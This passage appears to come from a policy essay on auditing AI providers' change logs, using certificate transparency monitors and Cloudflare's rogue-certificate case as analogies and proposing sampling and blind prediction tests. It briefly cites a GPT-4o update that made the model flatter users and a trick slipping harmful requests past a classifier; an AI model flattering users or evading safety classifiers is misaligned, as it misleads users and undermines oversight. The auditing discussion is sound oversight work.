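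One remedy is to compare monitors with each other. In *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (2024), Sun, Lin and colleagues used a program to send the same searches to six monitors for 52 days. They compared the results for 8.26 million certificates, covering about 6,000 web domains, and found 14 potential faults in the monitors' design or software. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) considers what a domain owner can do after a hired monitor has failed to raise an alarm. It describes a version of the system with receipts that would let the owner test whether the monitor had misbehaved.

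A monitor can also fail because it sends too many alerts. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for one of Cloudflare's best-known internet addresses without permission. The first dated from February 2024, but Cloudflare learned of them only around the start of September 2025, from outsiders. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

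Cloudflare runs certificate logs and offers alerts to its customers. "We failed three times," it said, according to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. Its alerts did not work for certificates issued to IP addresses, it had not set up adequate filters, and it manages a huge number of names and certificates. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* explains that the company later stopped alerting customers to certificates it had issued itself, so that unexpected ones would stand out.

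Filtering a configuration log is harder than filtering a certificate log, because a hospital has no list of the changes it expects its AI provider to make, whereas Cloudflare knows which certificates it ordered. If the hospital relies on the provider to label entries as "major" or "minor", it will miss any important change that the provider considers minor. It would do better to ask for alerts about every change to particular layers, such as thresholds and routing.

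### Checks on a whole log

A verifier who suspects that a log is uninformative can start by sampling 100 entries at random and counting those that make a testable claim about behaviour. "Misses will rise by no more than 3 points" counts, but "improves safety" is too vague to test. If 12 of the 100 qualify, the share in a large log is probably between 7 and 20 per cent. The verifier should also work out the share for each layer of the configuration. A low overall share may be harmless if most entries record spelling corrections, but the same share among threshold changes would be alarming.

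With software, a verifier can easily strip out dates, numbers and hashes, then count how many entries are identical, how many fields contain "other" and how many optional fields are blank. Identical descriptions are fine when the maintenance jobs are identical too. But if the provider gives the same reason for prompt edits, threshold changes and new serving builds, readers learn little from it.

The verifier should then look for a failed test. In the earlier invented example, the quick test flagged 650 of 10,000 changes. At that rate, the chance of seeing no flags in 100 changes is about 1 in 800, so a log with 100 passes and no flags needs an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, since a careful provider fixes or abandons changes that fail and may log only those it releases. An auditor can check that the test is able to fail by asking the provider to run it on a configuration that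 ought to fail, such as one with the safety classifier switched off.

A verifier can test a log against known incidents by listing faults that users, journalists or the provider have reported and looking for the entry behind each one. An entry might give only the right date, or it might also identify the right layer or give readers some reason to expect the fault. For example, OpenAI's note on the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, gave the right date but no hint of that effect. A poor result doesn't prove dishonesty, because some faults also surprise the provider, as Anthropic's routing error did.

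An auditor can also compare the log with the provider's internal deployment records, much as Trujillo and colleagues compared the EU database with the platforms' reports. If engineers deployed 90 changes in a month and the log has 60 entries, the provider should be able to account for the other 30.

The most direct check would be a blind test of whether entries help people predict behaviour. This is a suggestion, not an established method. It might work as follows:

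1. An auditor measures one behaviour before and after each of 60 logged changes, using its own questions, and keeps the results secret. The auditor chooses the changes so that the behaviour shifted clearly in 30 cases and hardly at all in the other 30.
2. Readers who haven't used the product recently see each complete entry and say whether they think the behaviour shifted.
3. A second group sees only the date of each change and the layer it affected.
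4. The auditor compares the two groups' scores.

Someone who guessed would get about 30 right, and would have a less than 5 per cent chance of getting 37 or more. The second group is needed because the layer alone may be a clue. If readers of the full entries average 45 correct answers, the provider's descriptions have added almost nothing if the second group averages 44, but are useful if it averages 32.

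A language model could replace the readers at little cost, as in the prediction experiment by Karvonen and colleagues. The auditor would have to make sure that the model's training data did not describe the changes. The auditor should also choose behaviours that matter to users, because a provider that knew the questions in advance could write entries to suit them.

### The case for thin entries

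A log that does badly on all these checks may still be worth keeping. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. They had to drop one report from their data because somebody took it down before they had saved a proper copy. An append-only log would have kept the old audits available, even the uninformative ones.

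Old records can also become useful when someone has a better question. After outsiders alerted Cloudflare to the unauthorised certificates, the company investigated, found 12 of them and traced the problem back 18 months. Bekavac and Mayer used the history of X's repository to show that the 2023 code had multiplied the scores of paying, verified authors by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for those who didn't. The current system doesn't contain those explicit boosts. The history also helped them recognise the 36 missing settings as leftovers, because X had defined all of them in July 2023.

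Even a wrong entry has some value. X's claim that it used no automation was useless as a description of its moderation, but researchers could compare it with X's own report and ask X to explain the contradiction, which they couldn't have done if X had published nothing.

Heavier duties also create more work for providers. Suppose people have to grade 2,000 pairs of answers for each change, at two minutes a pair. One change would take about 67 hours, and a provider that made five changes a week would need eight or nine full-time graders. A large company could afford that, but a small one might update its system less often or stop offering it.

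Delaying a fix can do more harm than releasing it untested. If a newly discovered trick gets 500 harmful requests a day past a classifier, a provider that tests the fix for three days before releasing it will let through 1,500 more.

Stricter rules may not produce better information. When the EU database required platforms to state a content type, some wrote "other". Some employers in New York seem to have withheld bad audits because publishing them was riskier than breaking the law. A rule that punished providers for every failed test in a log would encourage them to choose easier tests.

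For minor or urgent changes, a thin entry is reasonable as long as the provider admits what is missing. A hospital that reads "not tested" knows that it may need to run its own tests, but it might skip them if it reads "Standard evaluation suite, passed".
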